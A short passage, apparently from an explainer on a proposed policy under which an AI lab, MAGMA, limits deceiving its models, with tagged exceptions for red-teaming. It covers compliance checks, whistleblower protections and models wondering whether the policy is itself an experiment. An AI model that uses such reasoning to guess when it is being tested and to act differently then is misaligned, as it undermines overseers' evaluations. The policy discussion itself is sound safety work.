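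A model would also have trouble checking whether MAGMA kept to its exceptions. Ruth can call her borrower's employer, but MAGMA itself would decide whether it could filter out the tags, and its own compliance officer would review how staff used them. The officer would publish a quarterly report, and MAGMA would promise not to punish whistleblowers. Forethought also hopes that later models will be trained on public discussion of the policy, and that advanced models will be able to tell that the discussion is real.

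Even then, a model might wonder whether the whole policy was part of an experiment. The draft therefore also limits what MAGMA may do outside the tags. Except in the red-teaming case, MAGMA could not make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy or were confused about it. Researchers would have to give up some experiments that could have taught them how models behave, including some that might have made AI safer. A model could treat that sacrifice as evidence of MAGMA's sincerity, but only if it could find out that MAGMA had made it.
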